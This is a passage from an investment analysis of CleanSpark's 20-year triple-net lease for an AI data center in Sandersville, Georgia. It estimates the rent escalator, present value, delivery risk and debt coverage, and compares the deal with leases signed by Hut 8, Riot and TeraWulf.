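CleanSpark has little relevant history of its own. On the August call, management said the company used to meet its hash rate forecasts, raise them and meet them again. That is only weak evidence that it can meet its delivery dates here, because installing mining machines in sheds is much easier than delivering a data hall that has to keep running through a power cut.

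Cipher Mining, another bitcoin miner, is a closer comparison. In November 2025 it announced $1.4 billion of notes to help pay for Barber Lake, a Texas data center that it expected tenants to move into in summer 2026, according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025). Fitch rated the notes BB-minus, three steps below investment grade, and cited "elevated completion risk", mainly because of the aggressive timeline.

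Cipher had allowed about seven to eleven months between the notes and the move. CleanSpark priced its notes on 18 September 2026, 12 to 15 months before the first hall is due. By this measure, CleanSpark has allowed several months more than Cipher did in the schedule that worried Fitch. The comparison is rough because companies can sell notes at any stage of construction, and Cipher may have been further along when it sold its notes.

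The date Cipher's tenants actually moved in would be a more useful comparison. Cipher's financial reports for the second half of 2026 should help establish it, since a landlord should be recording rent from any hall it has delivered. Until someone compares the actual and promised dates for Cipher and a few other miners, we can't reliably say how often these conversions run late. Fitch's rating does show that the agency considered the risk serious, even for a project with signed tenants.

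### Signs of a delay

If the project falls behind, the tenant's remedies will depend on the lease. Outsiders should be able to see trouble well before the end of 2027, though, and some of the best evidence doesn't come from CleanSpark:

- **Permits.** Local building permits and inspections should show when each part of the building starts and passes. Backup generators generally need an air-quality permit from the state, so a missing permit in mid-2027 would be a bad sign.
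- **The line from the substation.** The city council's minutes may record easements, contracts and work on the connection. It should be well advanced by summer 2027 if the first hall is to begin its tests in time.
- **Aerial photographs.** A hall due in the fourth quarter should have a roof by about the middle of the year, with generators and cooling equipment arriving around it. Bare foundations in July would make the date very hard to believe.
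- **Spending.** Spread evenly from October 2026 to March 2028, the estimated cost comes to between $290 million and $350 million a quarter. Builders usually spend less at the start and more in the middle, so a slow winter means little. Two quarters far below that range in mid-2027 would mean a lot.
- **Power used for mining.** If the miners at Sandersville are still drawing nearly 250 MW in January 2028, the data center can't be using much. CleanSpark's companywide monthly figure is a weaker guide, because new mining in Texas could hide a fall in Georgia.
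- **CleanSpark's wording.** In August it promised a first hall "ready for service" in the fourth quarter. A change to "initial deliveries", "substantially complete" or "around year-end" could be the first public hint of a problem, as could silence about the later halls.

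## Reading the lease and judging the tenant

The cost to CleanSpark of a late data hall depends on the lease, which outsiders know only from the company's descriptions. CleanSpark has said a lot about who pays the running costs, and that split favors the company. It has said very little about deadlines and exit rights, which matter more until the building is finished. The tenant appears to have excellent credit, but it could still leave if the lease gave it valid grounds.

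### Who pays for what

Under a gross lease, the tenant pays a single rent, and the landlord pays property tax, insurance and maintenance out of it. A triple-net lease moves those three costs to the tenant. But "triple-net" has no fixed legal meaning, and two such leases can assign roof repairs to different parties, so each cost is worth checking separately. CleanSpark's managers discussed most of these costs on the August earnings call, which StatementDog transcribed.

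| Cost | Who pays | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax | Tenant | Confirmed by Schultz |
| Insurance | Tenant | Confirmed by Schultz; landlords normally insure a building during construction |
| Routine maintenance | Tenant | Confirmed by Schultz, down to the grass and the light bulbs |
| Replacing worn-out equipment | Tenant | Confirmed by Schultz as "maintenance CapEx" |
| Repairs to the roof and structure | Probably the tenant | Practice varies, and nobody mentioned them specifically |
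| Upkeep of the substations and power line | Not CleanSpark | Confirmed by Sudock, who didn't say who does pay |
| Electricity | Tenant | Implied by Schultz's statement that all operating costs pass to the tenant |
| Computers | Tenant | CleanSpark's July announcement |
| Construction | CleanSpark | CleanSpark's July announcement; the treatment of overruns is unknown |

The tenant's duty to replace worn-out equipment is valuable to CleanSpark, which would otherwise have to save part of the rent for it. Backup batteries usually need replacing well within 20 years, and some chillers, pumps and generators may too. But a tenant with three years left on the lease has little reason to buy a chiller that lasts 20, so CleanSpark could get back a building full of worn machinery. Leases usually deal with this by setting the condition in which the tenant must return the property, but CleanSpark hasn't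 described any such clause.

Electricity is likely to be the largest running cost. At an assumed price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, a fully loaded campus with 25% overhead would use about $96 million of power a year, or 29% of the average rent. CleanSpark currently buys the power from the city and hasn't said whether the tenant will take over that contract or repay CleanSpark. If the tenant repays it, CleanSpark would still owe the city even when the tenant disputed a bill or paid late.

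CleanSpark will probably still have to deal with construction defects for the first year or two after handing over the keys, although Schultz said it will "basically walk away." If a cooling pipe leaks in the third month, the tenant will blame bad construction, and a landlord that builds to order is normally liable for defects for some time. CleanSpark could pass such claims on to its contractor if the contractor's warranty covers the same defects for as long.

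### How the lease differs from colocation

In colocation, the landlord also runs the building. Its engineers keep the power and cooling working, and it usually promises a certain level of uptime and refunds part of the fee when it falls short. Landlords charge more for this service. CleanSpark has never run an AI data center, so leaving the job to the tenant avoids a risk it is poorly placed to take. In return, CleanSpark earns nothing extra if the site runs well.

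These differences make headline rents hard to compare. Schultz compared the 100% NOI margin he expects at Sandersville with 80% or 85% under a modified gross lease, in which landlord and tenant split the running costs. By his figures, a landlord with a modified gross lease would have to charge $388 million to $413 million a year to keep the $330 million CleanSpark expects. A deal with 20% higher rent could leave its landlord no better off. Schultz has an obvious interest in making this argument, but his arithmetic is correct.

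A triple-net lease also protects the landlord from rising costs. Suppose a landlord with a modified gross lease starts with rent of $388 million and costs of $58 million, and rent grows by 2% a year while costs grow by 4%. By the twentieth year, the landlord's margin would fall from 85% to about 78%. CleanSpark's tenant takes that risk instead, along with the risk that the county raises property tax or insurers raise premiums after a bad hurricane season.

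### Testing the NOI claim

CleanSpark expects $6.6 billion of rent over 20 years, an average of $330 million a year, and it also gives the average NOI as about $330 million. It may well have derived one figure from the other, so the match is weak evidence for either. Both figures are also rounded. If CleanSpark rounded total rent to the nearest $100 million and NOI to the nearest $10 million, the true margin could be 98%. The other 2% would be between $6 million and $7 million a year, enough to pay for the accountants, lawyers and property managers that even a hands-off landlord needs.

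The claim is believable, but it doesn't mean the income is safe. If the tenant withheld half the rent, CleanSpark's NOI would also fall by about half, and the margin would still be close to 100%. The margin could also drop for a harmless reason. If CleanSpark buys the electricity and counts the tenant's repayments as revenue, the margin will fall because revenue will be higher and NOI will be the same.

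NOI leaves out interest, tax, depreciation, debt repayments and head office costs such as executives' pay. Depreciation would be $88 million to $105 million a year if the estimated construction cost were spread evenly over the 20-year lease, leaving $225 million to $243 million of the average NOI before interest and tax. The depreciation in CleanSpark's accounts will differ, since buildings usually last longer than 20 years and some equipment wears out sooner. Income will also be below the average in the early years because the rent rises every year.

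### Deadlines, rent reductions and termination

Davis Polk, CleanSpark's law firm, calls the contract a "development lease agreement". In such a lease, the landlord agrees to build the property as well as lease it, and the tenant's duty to pay normally depends on delivery. CleanSpark said in its July announcement that it has to meet milestones, including obtaining financing and completing construction. If it misses them, the consequences "could include rent abatements and/or termination". An abatement is a temporary reduction or suspension of rent.

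Baird reported in November that the project was fully funded, so CleanSpark has probably met the financing milestone, at least in substance. The construction milestones remain, and CleanSpark has not published their dates or the penalty for missing them.

Leases of this kind often give the tenant rent-free days for each day of delay. A data hall with a fifth of the campus's capacity would bring in about $5.5 million a month at the average rent. If it were delivered three months late and the tenant received one free day for each late day, CleanSpark would give up about $16.5 million on top of waiting three months for the rent to start. If the whole campus were that late, the free rent would be worth about $82.5 million. These amounts would be somewhat lower because the rent starts below its average, but a lease can also grant two free days for each late one. CleanSpark could survive penalties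 of this size, though they would come when it had little other income.

Termination would be far worse for CleanSpark, leaving it with an unfinished building designed to another company's specifications and more than $2 billion of debt. Tenants can usually terminate only once a final deadline has passed, some months after the target date, and landlords usually get extra time for storms and other events outside their control. It would be useful to know whether the Sandersville lease counts a delay by the city's electric department as such an event.

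Even after a missed deadline, a tenant that needs the computers running would rather wait three months than start again elsewhere, as long as grid power is scarce. It would have more reason to leave if its plans changed or rents fell. CleanSpark is therefore most likely to lose the tenant when a replacement would be hardest to find. On the August call, Schultz was confident that other companies would rush to take the Texas sites if this tenant dropped out, but that assumes the market stays strong.

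CleanSpark's July list of risks also includes interruptions to the power supply after construction is complete. If CleanSpark had no duties after handover, it would have little reason to worry about power cuts, unless the lease lets the tenant pay less, or leave, when the power fails for long enough. The warning may only be legal caution, but together with the interruptible power agreement that the city council approved in October, it makes the clause on power failures one of the most important in the lease.

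A copy of the lease among the exhibits to CleanSpark's annual report would answer much of this, even if the company blacked out the dates and amounts. These are the clauses to read first:

- **Start of the rent.** The tenant may start paying as it accepts each hall, or only once it has several. The 20 years may also run separately for each hall.
- **Final deadline.** The length of the gap between the target date and the tenant's right to leave is CleanSpark's real margin for error. The clause should also say whether one late hall lets the tenant give up the whole campus or only that hall.
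- **Lenders' rights.** Lenders usually want notice of a landlord's breach and time to repair it before the tenant can terminate.
- **Early exit.** Some tenants can end a long lease by paying a fee. CleanSpark calls the $6.6 billion "contracted revenue", but it hasn't said that the tenant has no such option.
- **Transfer.** If the tenant can pass the lease to a weaker company and free itself of the obligation, its credit rating is worth much less to CleanSpark.
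- **CleanSpark's own guarantee.** The landlord is an affiliate, so the tenant may have asked the parent company to guarantee completion. That would put the rest of CleanSpark's assets at risk if the project failed.

The investors who bought the notes may already know some of the answers. Bond issuers usually give buyers an offering document that describes the main contracts, often in more detail than a press release.

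### What is known about the tenant

Schultz said on the August call that the tenant wanted to stay "somewhat anonymous" and that the campus would house proprietary technology. The tenant had allowed CleanSpark to describe it only as a "high-investment-grade global technology company." On 25 November CFi.CN still described it only as a tenant with high credit. Secrecy is common in these deals, and Hut 8's tenant in Texas is also unnamed, so it is not a warning sign in itself. But investors have to take CleanSpark's word for the tenant's credit quality, which is the most important fact about the lease.

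The tenant's name may not come out when the rent starts, either. US accounting rules require a company to disclose how much revenue it gets from any customer that provides at least 10% of the total, but not who the customer is. The county's deed records are a better place to look. Tenants with long leases often record a short notice there to protect their rights against later buyers and lenders. The notice has to name the tenant, although large companies sometimes sign through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names.

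The tenant's plans for the site are almost as vague. In July CleanSpark spoke of "a range of computing workloads" and did not say that the campus was for AI. In August Schultz called it a "high-performance compute AI data center". Both descriptions could be true, since a large technology company could run AI alongside its other services. How the tenant uses the site should have little effect on the rent during the first 20 years, because a tenant normally owes rent whether or not it uses its computers, but it could affect what happens afterwards. A company that can use the building for many purposes has more reason to stay if demand for AI weakens. A building fitted closely around one company's technology would also be harder to let to anyone else.

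### How much a strong credit rating protects

Schultz said in August that the tenant's credit rating was "amongst the highest in the cohort", without defining the cohort. If that is a fair description, the tenant is very unlikely to run out of money in the next few years, but the lease lasts much longer. General Electric lost its AAA rating, the highest possible, in 2009, and by late 2018 S&P rated it BBB-plus, two steps above the investment-grade minimum. GE kept paying its bills, but a landlord that had signed a 20-year lease with it when it was rated AAA would have had a noticeably weaker tenant within a decade.

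The rating matters because a landlord's rights are weak if the tenant goes bankrupt. US law lets a bankrupt tenant reject a lease and caps the landlord's claim for future rent. With 20 years left, the cap is three years' rent, or about $990 million at Sandersville's average, and CleanSpark would normally have to share any available money with other unsecured creditors. The $6.6 billion therefore depends on the tenant's ability to stay out of bankruptcy, so CleanSpark was right to care more about the tenant's credit than about the last few percent of rent.

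Which company signed also matters, because a credit rating belongs to a particular legal entity and a parent is not automatically liable for its subsidiary's rent. CleanSpark and Davis Polk both say that the lease is "directly" with the technology company, which suggests that the rated company itself signed. If a subsidiary signed, CleanSpark would need a guarantee from the parent to rely on the parent's credit.

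In July, The Energy Mag's *CleanSpark Signs $6.6B Data Center Lease, Puts Texas Portfolio Under Exclusivity* noted that CleanSpark had not disclosed whether the tenant would provide guarantees or prepayments. Schultz said in August that the deal had no "credit wrappers", meaning guarantees from a stronger company. That is fine for a lease signed by the rated company itself, because hardly any stronger company could guarantee it. Nobody mentioned prepayments on the call. Prepayments would help, because a tenant with its own money in the building is less likely to abandon it.

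The tenant could easily afford 20 years of rent and a long legal dispute over a missed milestone, but its high credit rating doesn't measure how much it wants to be in Sandersville. The Energy Mag also pointed out that the lease exposes CleanSpark to a single large customer. If that tenant left, CleanSpark would lose all its income from the campus.

### Comparison with the leases that Google backed

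TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner, solved the credit problem differently, with a partial guarantee from Google. In August 2025 it had three 10-year leases with Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, at its Lake Mariner campus in western New York. *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), from Fluidstack's law firm, Cooley, describes the terms. The leases cover more than 360 MW of critical IT load and about $6.7 billion of rent, almost the same total as CleanSpark's. Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations.

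Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, rents computing power to others, so its ability to pay depends on its own customers. A lender that might hesitate to rely on Fluidstack for ten years can rely on Google up to the amount of the guarantee, which is about 48% of the rent. If the rent were level, at $670 million a year, the guarantee would cover a little under five years. If Fluidstack failed in the first year, more than half the remaining rent would lack Google's backing. After the fifth year, the guarantee could cover nearly all the remaining rent, provided it doesn't shrink over time. Cooley does not say whether it shrinks, or what Google must do if Fluidstack stops paying.

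CleanSpark's lease is simpler. If the rated company signed it, that company owes all the rent, and CleanSpark doesn't have to work out which part a guarantor would pay. CleanSpark also doesn't have to compensate a guarantor. Schultz said CleanSpark had given away no equity for a "backstop", a common term for such a guarantee.

One advantage of the TeraWulf arrangement is that two companies stand behind part of the rent. If Fluidstack failed, Google would still owe what it had guaranteed, and the bankruptcy cap on the landlord's claim against Fluidstack would not normally reduce that amount. CleanSpark has no second company to turn to, but its position is probably still better because its tenant, which is rated near the top of the scale, is much less likely to fail than Fluidstack.

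The TeraWulf deals have similar totals to CleanSpark's lease but differ in length. They are also colocation leases, so TeraWulf presumably has more to do after handover than CleanSpark will.

### What became of the Texas exclusivity

The tenant at first seemed to want much more than Sandersville. Schultz said in August that CleanSpark had put information about Sandersville and the two Texas sites in a virtual data room, a secure website where possible tenants can study a project's documents. He said everyone who entered wanted all three sites. The eventual Sandersville tenant pushed for exclusivity in Texas, and the exclusivity agreement referred to many of the terms in the Georgia lease. Schultz said the tenant hoped to reuse those terms in a "rinse and repeat format".

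The Texas sites were less ready than the figure of 885 MW suggested. Both needed approval from ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid and was reviewing large new customers together in a process called "batch zero". Sudock explained where each part stood:

| Site | Power | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sealy | Nearly 300 MW | Approved by ERCOT in 2025; needed a final decision under the new process |
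| Brazoria, first phase | 300 MW | Provisional go-ahead in 2026; needed the same final decision |
| Brazoria, second phase | Up to 300 MW | Waiting to learn whether ERCOT would require further study |

So none of the 885 MW had final permission to connect. In the week of the call, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center project seeking a grid connection in Texas, which delayed the decisions. An analyst on the call asked whether a temporary ban on AI data centers that Austin County had adopted on 27 July would affect Sealy. Schultz replied that the ban was temporary and that courts had overturned many similar measures.

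He said that the exclusivity was intact and that talks with the tenant had continued without interruption. When an analyst asked whether the two sides had discussed changing the exclusivity deadline, he didn't give a date or say that they had agreed to extend it. The exclusivity had expired by late November, though the tenant was still among the companies in talks.

CFi.CN attributes the expiry to changes in the regulatory environment. This is plausible, because a company planning a huge data center would hesitate to sign for land that might not get its power. However, CFi.CN's report is a short summary that quotes nobody, and regulation can at most explain why the two sides had not signed a lease before the period ended, not why they let it end. The tenant may have declined an extension, or CleanSpark may have preferred to look for a better offer. Schultz had said in August that rents were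 rising and that CleanSpark would probably get more value if it had to offer the sites to the market again. The recording of the November earnings call should show which explanation management gave and whether anyone asked who had chosen not to extend.

The political obstacles have started to ease. *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reported on 17 November that the state's environmental agency was resuming approvals that Abbott had ordered it to pause. By then, Abbott had lost his bid for reelection. Environmental permits are separate from grid connections, so this doesn't give CleanSpark a final answer from ERCOT, but it makes a new agreement somewhat more plausible.

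Nothing suggests that the expiry changes the Georgia lease. The tenant is still interested in Texas, which is a mildly reassuring sign of how it sees CleanSpark. But for now, an investor should value Sealy and Brazoria as sites without a tenant.

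## Working out what the rent and extension options are worth

The Georgia rent is the part of the July agreement that an investor can value now, but the headline totals overstate its value. CleanSpark expects $6.6 billion over 20 years, with well over half arriving in the second decade. At a discount rate of 8%, the 20 years of rent are worth about $3.0 billion on the day the rent begins. The two extension options raise the headline total to $11.6 billion, but they would add only about $0.7 billion of present value even if the tenant were certain to use both.

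### From the total to a price per kilowatt

The average rent of $330 million a year is $1.89 million per megawatt of critical IT load. Landlords often quote a monthly price per kilowatt, and on that basis Sandersville averages about $157. If CleanSpark rounded the $6.6 billion total to the nearest $100 million, the true average is between $156 and $158.

The rent in any year could be well above or below the average. CleanSpark has not disclosed the rent escalator, so outsiders have to work out the first year's rent themselves.

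### Inferring the escalator

If the rent never rose, the 30-year total would be one and a half times the 20-year total of $6.6 billion, or $9.9 billion. CleanSpark's 30-year figure is $11.6 billion, or 1.76 times the 20-year total, so it must expect higher rent in the extension years.

Suppose the rent starts at R and grows at a constant rate g for all 30 years. The total over N years is then:

R × ((1 + g)ᴺ − 1) ÷ g

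Dividing the 30-year total by the 20-year total cancels R and leaves g as the only unknown:

((1 + g)³⁰ − 1) ÷ ((1 + g)²⁰ − 1) = 11.6 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 1.76

This is easiest to solve by trial and error. A rate of 2% gives a ratio of 1.67, 3% gives 1.77 and 3.5% gives 1.83. The best fit is about 2.9%. Because both totals are rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.74 to 1.78, which puts the escalator between 2.7% and 3.1%. The obvious candidate is 3%, because it is the only whole number in that range. A 3% escalator fits if the 20-year total before rounding is between $6.55 billion and $6.58 billion.

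Hut 8's lease at Beacon Point, its campus in Nueces County, Texas, is a useful test of the method because its rent escalator is public. The rate is 3% a year, according to crypto.news. Bloomberg Law gives the lease's total value as $9.8 billion over 15 years and $25.1 billion over 30. With those totals, the formula gives an escalator of 3.0%, which matches the published rate.

The same method gives an annual rent increase of about 3% for a lease at Rockdale, Texas, by Riot Platforms, another bitcoin miner. That lease should bring in $9.1 billion over 20 years, or $16.1 billion with two five-year extensions, according to *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*, a summary by Riot's law firm, Foley & Lardner. The summary doesn't give the actual rate of increase, so this comparison shows only that 3% would be unremarkable.

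The 3% figure for Sandersville is still an inference, and it assumes that rent rises at the same rate for all 30 years. A 2% escalator with an extra 13% increase at the start of year 21 would produce the same two totals, but the first year's rent would then be about $272 million instead of $246 million. If the lease or CleanSpark's annual report gives the actual rent schedule, it should replace this estimate.

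### What CleanSpark would collect each year

Rearranging the formula for the total gives the first year's rent:

$6.6 billion × 0.03 ÷ (1.03²⁰ − 1) ≈ $246 million

That is $1.40 million per megawatt a year, or about $117 per kilowatt a month. The rent would reach its $330 million average in year 11 and rise to about $431 million in year 20. The first year's rent would be $253 million with a 2.7% escalator, the low end of the range, and $243 million with a 3.1% escalator, the high end. CleanSpark will collect less in the first 12 months if it hands over the halls in stages and the tenant pays for each as it arrives.

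CleanSpark's reported revenue may not show that the rent starts low. US accounting rules generally require a landlord to spread fixed rent increases evenly over the lease, so the company could report $330 million of rent in the first full year while collecting $246 million. The other $84 million would be revenue it had not yet collected in cash. Once the lease is running, the notes to the annual accounts should list the payments due in each of the next five years, which would show how the rent rises.

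Whether the 3% annual increase raises the rent's buying power depends on inflation. With inflation at 2%, buying power would rise by about 1% a year. With inflation at 5%, it would be 31% lower in year 20 than in year 1. The triple-net terms protect CleanSpark from rising running costs but not from this loss of buying power.

### Discounting the rent

A dollar due in 2047 is worth much less than a dollar due in 2028, because the recipient can invest the earlier dollar in the meantime and because more can go wrong before the later one arrives. At a discount rate of 8% a year, a payment's value today is its amount divided by 1.08 once for each year until it is due.

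This table applies that to the 3% schedule, treating each year's rent as a single payment at the end of the year:

| Year of the lease | Rent | Value when rent begins, at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $246 million | $227 million |
| 5 | $276 million | $188 million |
| 10 | $320 million | $148 million |
| 15 | $372 million | $117 million |
| 20 | $431 million | $92 million |
| 21 (first extension) | $444 million | $88 million |
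| 25 | $499 million | $73 million |
| 30 (end of second extension) | $579 million | $58 million |

The rent rises by 3% a year, but its present value falls by nearly 5% a year because the discount rate is higher than the escalator. Adding up all of the first 20 years gives $3.0 billion. The shortcut is:

$246 million × (1 − (1.03 ÷ 1.08)²⁰) ÷ (0.08 − 0.03) ≈ $3.0 billion

Discounting a flat $330 million a year, with no escalator, gives a present value of $3.24 billion. This is almost 8% too high because it moves rent from the later years to the earlier ones. The exact escalator matters much less. Any rate between 2.7% and 3.1% gives a present value between $3.00 billion and $3.03 billion, because rent that grows faster also starts lower.

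Tenants normally pay monthly, which would raise the value from $3.0 billion to about $3.1 billion. The $3.0 billion is the value on the day the rent begins, and a year earlier the same rent is worth $2.8 billion.

The choice of discount rate matters more than any of this. One benchmark is the bonds Fleet Data Centers issued for a Nevada data center with a similar kind of lease. The data center's tenant is rated AA-minus, three steps below the top of the scale, and has leased the whole project triple-net for 197 months. Fleet's lenders get 6.5% interest and a first claim on the assets, and their notes mature in 2031. CleanSpark's shareholders will wait much longer and come behind the lenders, so they should want more than 6.5%. A rate of 8% is a reasonable middle case, though nobody can prove it is right.

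| Discount rate | First 20 years | Both extensions, if certain |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | $3.42 billion | $1.02 billion |
| 8% | $3.01 billion | $0.72 billion |
| 10% | $2.57 billion | $0.45 billion |

These values count only the rent and do not subtract the cost of the building or the interest on CleanSpark's debt. They also assume that CleanSpark delivers on time and that the tenant stays for the full 20 years. If the tenant had a right to leave after ten years, the present value of the rent that CleanSpark could rely on would fall from $3.0 billion to about $1.9 billion, before any exit fee.

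### Why the extensions are worth so little

The ten extension years account for $5.0 billion of the $11.6 billion headline total, or 43%, but only about 19% of the present value of all 30 years of rent. If rent grows 3% a year, the first five-year option would bring in about $2.4 billion, worth $0.4 billion when discounted to the start of the rent. The second would bring in $2.7 billion, worth $0.3 billion on the same basis.

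Even these figures assume that the tenant stays, which only the tenant can decide. CleanSpark listed uncertainty about the extensions among its risks in July. As year 20 approaches, probably in 2047, the tenant can compare the extension rent with the price of similar space elsewhere. It can stay if the extension is cheaper, or otherwise leave or use the threat of leaving to negotiate a lower rent.

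This makes the options a cost to CleanSpark as well as a possible source of income. Suppose the contract rent in the extension years averages $500 million a year, and the market rent for the campus is equally likely to be $700 million or $300 million. If it is $700 million, the tenant extends and pays $500 million. If it is $300 million, the tenant leaves and CleanSpark leases the campus to someone else at that rent. CleanSpark therefore receives $400 million a year on average, compared with $500 million if it had granted no options and charged the market rent. In this example, granting the options costs CleanSpark $100 million a year for ten years, or about $140 million in present value when the rent begins.

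The example assumes that the lease fixes the extension rent in advance. Some leases instead reset the rent to the market level at each extension, which removes most of the tenant's advantage. CleanSpark hasn't said which method applies. If the rent resets, the $5.0 billion is the company's forecast of the market in the 2050s and deserves very little weight.

With a fixed 3% escalator, the extension would start at $2.54 million per megawatt, 81% more than the rent when the building was new. If general prices rise by 2.5% a year, they will be up 64% by then. For the extension rent to match the market, a 20-year-old data center would have to rent for about 10% more, after inflation, than it did when new. That would be unusual for an old building full of machinery, but it could happen if grid power stays very scarce or if the original rent was a bargain.

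AI hardware has already outgrown many older buildings. Data halls from 2007 were typically designed for racks that drew a few kilowatts each, while a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, introduced in 2024, draws around 120 kilowatts. Nobody knows what computers will need in 2048. The land and the grid connection should stay useful much longer than the cooling system, so the campus would probably still be worth something to another tenant, but CleanSpark might have to rebuild much of the interior first.

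Today's rents reflect a shortage of sites with power. If utilities and developers catch up with demand over 20 years, or if computing comes to need less electricity, rents will fall and the tenant will have cheaper sites to choose from.

The two problems could easily occur together. If the tenant left after year 20, the campus stood empty for a year, and a new tenant then paid half the extension rent for the next nine years, the new rent would have a present value of about $315 million at the start of the original lease. If CleanSpark also had to spend $5 million per megawatt on a refit, the present value would fall to about $130 million. The refit cost is a guess, but the example shows that the extension years could be worth far less than $0.7 billion even if the campus still had some value.

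Moving 175 MW of computers is expensive and disruptive, so a tenant that still needs the site might accept a rent somewhat above the market for five more years. The second option lets it decide again at year 25 whether to stay.

Some highly rated technology companies that lease a whole campus give the landlord a residual value guarantee, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). The tenant promises to make up the difference if the property is worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends. CleanSpark has not announced one, so it probably bears the risk that the building will become outdated.

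### Comparing the rent with Hut 8 and Riot

Schultz warned on CleanSpark's August call that headline comparisons between data center deals "can be misleading". He is right, including about some comparisons that flatter CleanSpark. The Hut 8 and Riot leases are the most useful comparisons because both landlords are bitcoin miners that signed within about three months of the Sandersville lease.

| | Sandersville | Beacon Point, first lease | Rockdale |
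|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | CleanSpark | Hut 8 | Riot |
| Rent in the initial term | $6.6 billion | $9.8 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Initial term | 20 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| Total over 30 years | $11.6 billion | $25.1 billion | $16.1 billion |
| Critical IT load | 175 MW | 352 MW | 191 MW |
| Average rent per megawatt a year | $1.89 million | $1.86 million | $2.38 million |
| Escalator | 3% (inferred) | 3% (disclosed) | 3% (inferred) |
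| First-year rent per megawatt | $1.40 million | $1.50 million | $1.77 million |

Hut 8 gets about 7% more rent per megawatt at Beacon Point than CleanSpark would get at Sandersville in each of the first 15 years. Over that period, Sandersville would average $1.74 million per megawatt a year, against $1.86 million for Beacon Point. Sandersville's average over its full term is slightly higher than Beacon Point's only because its lease is longer and, with a 3% escalator, includes more of the expensive later years.

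Running costs don't explain the gap, because both leases are triple-net. A different way of counting megawatts doesn't explain it either. Quartz (2026) reported that Hut 8 has leased out 704 MW of IT capacity on its 1-gigawatt site, so the ratio of gross capacity to IT capacity is about 1.42, the same as at Sandersville. Both landlords also describe their tenants as high-investment-grade.

The buildings may differ, though. Hut 8's law firm, King & Spalding, says the first phase of Hut 8's project follows DSX, Nvidia's standard design for large AI data centers. If that design costs more to build than the one CleanSpark's tenant wants, Hut 8 needs a higher rent to earn the same return. It is also unclear whether CleanSpark's $6.6 billion includes payment for the fit-out work it agreed to do beyond the original lease.

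If the buildings are equivalent, the 7% difference has a present value of about $200 million over CleanSpark's 20 years. CleanSpark may have accepted less because it had never built a data center for a tenant, or because it got a longer commitment in return. Years 16 to 20 add about $2.0 billion of rent, worth roughly $0.5 billion when discounted to the date rent begins, whereas Hut 8's tenant can leave before those years. Counting only the initial terms, the rent is worth $17.2 million per megawatt at Sandersville and $15.2 million at Beacon Point. A landlord worried about rents in the 2040s could reasonably prefer CleanSpark's deal.

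Hut 8 has disclosed stronger protection against an early exit than CleanSpark has. Its lease is "take-or-pay", so the tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the space, and the tenant can't end the lease just because its plans change, according to Particle.news' *Hut 8 Lands $9.8 Billion, 15-Year Lease*. CleanSpark's lease may well have the same terms, since lenders like them, but the company hasn't said so. How CleanSpark's 20-year lease compares with Hut 8's 15-year lease depends on whether it has them.

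Hut 8's second lease is weak evidence against Schultz's claim in August 2026 that rates were rising. In July the same tenant leased another 352 MW for another $9.8 billion, on what BTW Media called substantially the same terms as in May. The evidence is weak because the tenant may have settled the price of the second phase when it signed for the first.

Average rent under Riot's Rockdale lease is 26% higher than under CleanSpark's. Riot's delivery dates are similar, with the first 96 MW due in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028. But Riot expects to keep a smaller share of the rent. It estimates NOI of $7.3 billion to $8.2 billion, according to Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms*, whose headline pairs this with the 30-year rent of $16.1 billion. The NOI figure almost certainly covers only the first 20 years. It would be 80% to 90% of the $9.1 billion rent for that period, a normal margin for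 a landlord that pays some of the running costs, but only about half of $16.1 billion.

Riot's average NOI is therefore $1.91 million to $2.15 million per megawatt a year, compared with about $1.89 million at Sandersville. This reduces Riot's advantage from 26% to between 1% and 14%.

The tenants' credit may account for the rest. Riot called its tenant only a "leading frontier AI lab", and Bloomberg later identified it as Anthropic, the developer of Claude, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Signs $9.1 Billion, 20-Year Compute Deal With Riot Platforms* (2026). A landlord would normally charge a young AI company more than an established company with a very high credit rating, because the young company is more likely to stop paying during a 20-year lease.

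One way to allow for this is to discount Riot's income at a higher rate. If both companies' income is discounted at 8% and Riot's margin stays constant, Riot's NOI is worth $17.4 million to $19.6 million per megawatt, compared with $17.2 million for CleanSpark's. Raising Riot's rate to about 8.9% lowers the middle of its range to CleanSpark's value, and at 10% the whole range is below it. An investor who would add a full percentage point to the discount rate because of Riot's tenant would therefore slightly prefer CleanSpark's income, but Riot's is the better choice for anyone who sees little difference in risk.

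Another lease at Rockdale shows how much the rent depends on the building. Riot agreed to provide the chipmaker AMD with 25 MW for ten years for $311 million, according to Particle.news' *Riot Platforms Lands AMD AI Data-Center Lease After Buying Rockdale Site*. This averages $1.24 million per megawatt a year, the lowest rent of the four. But Riot planned to spend $3.6 million per megawatt on a retrofit, about a third of what CleanSpark expects to spend on its new building. Riot expects $25 million of NOI a year, which would recover the cost of the retrofit in under four years.

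CleanSpark said in August that the economics of its lease were "among the best in the space" after allowing for risk. The rents are consistent with a good deal, especially for a landlord that values 20 years of income from a strong tenant. But Hut 8, the closest comparison, signed two months earlier at a higher starting rent, so the rents don't suggest that CleanSpark got a better price by waiting.

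## Checking the construction debt against the rent

CleanSpark has to pay its lenders before its shareholders get anything from the rent. Interest on the construction debt is about $179 million a year, and the inferred first-year rent is $246 million. The rent covers the interest if the whole campus opens on time, but it leaves little room for delay. The debt falls due in 2031, long before the rent could repay it, so CleanSpark will have to borrow again.

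### What the campus should cost

At CleanSpark's estimate of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, the project would cost $1.75 billion to $2.1 billion. The first year's rent would be 12% to 14% of that, and the average rent of $330 million a year would be 16% to 19%. The first-year range is the fairer one to compare with the cost of the debt, because the notes mature before the rent reaches its average.

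The estimate probably leaves out the interest CleanSpark pays during construction, a large expense on a project that earns nothing for its first year or more.

### The notes of September 2026

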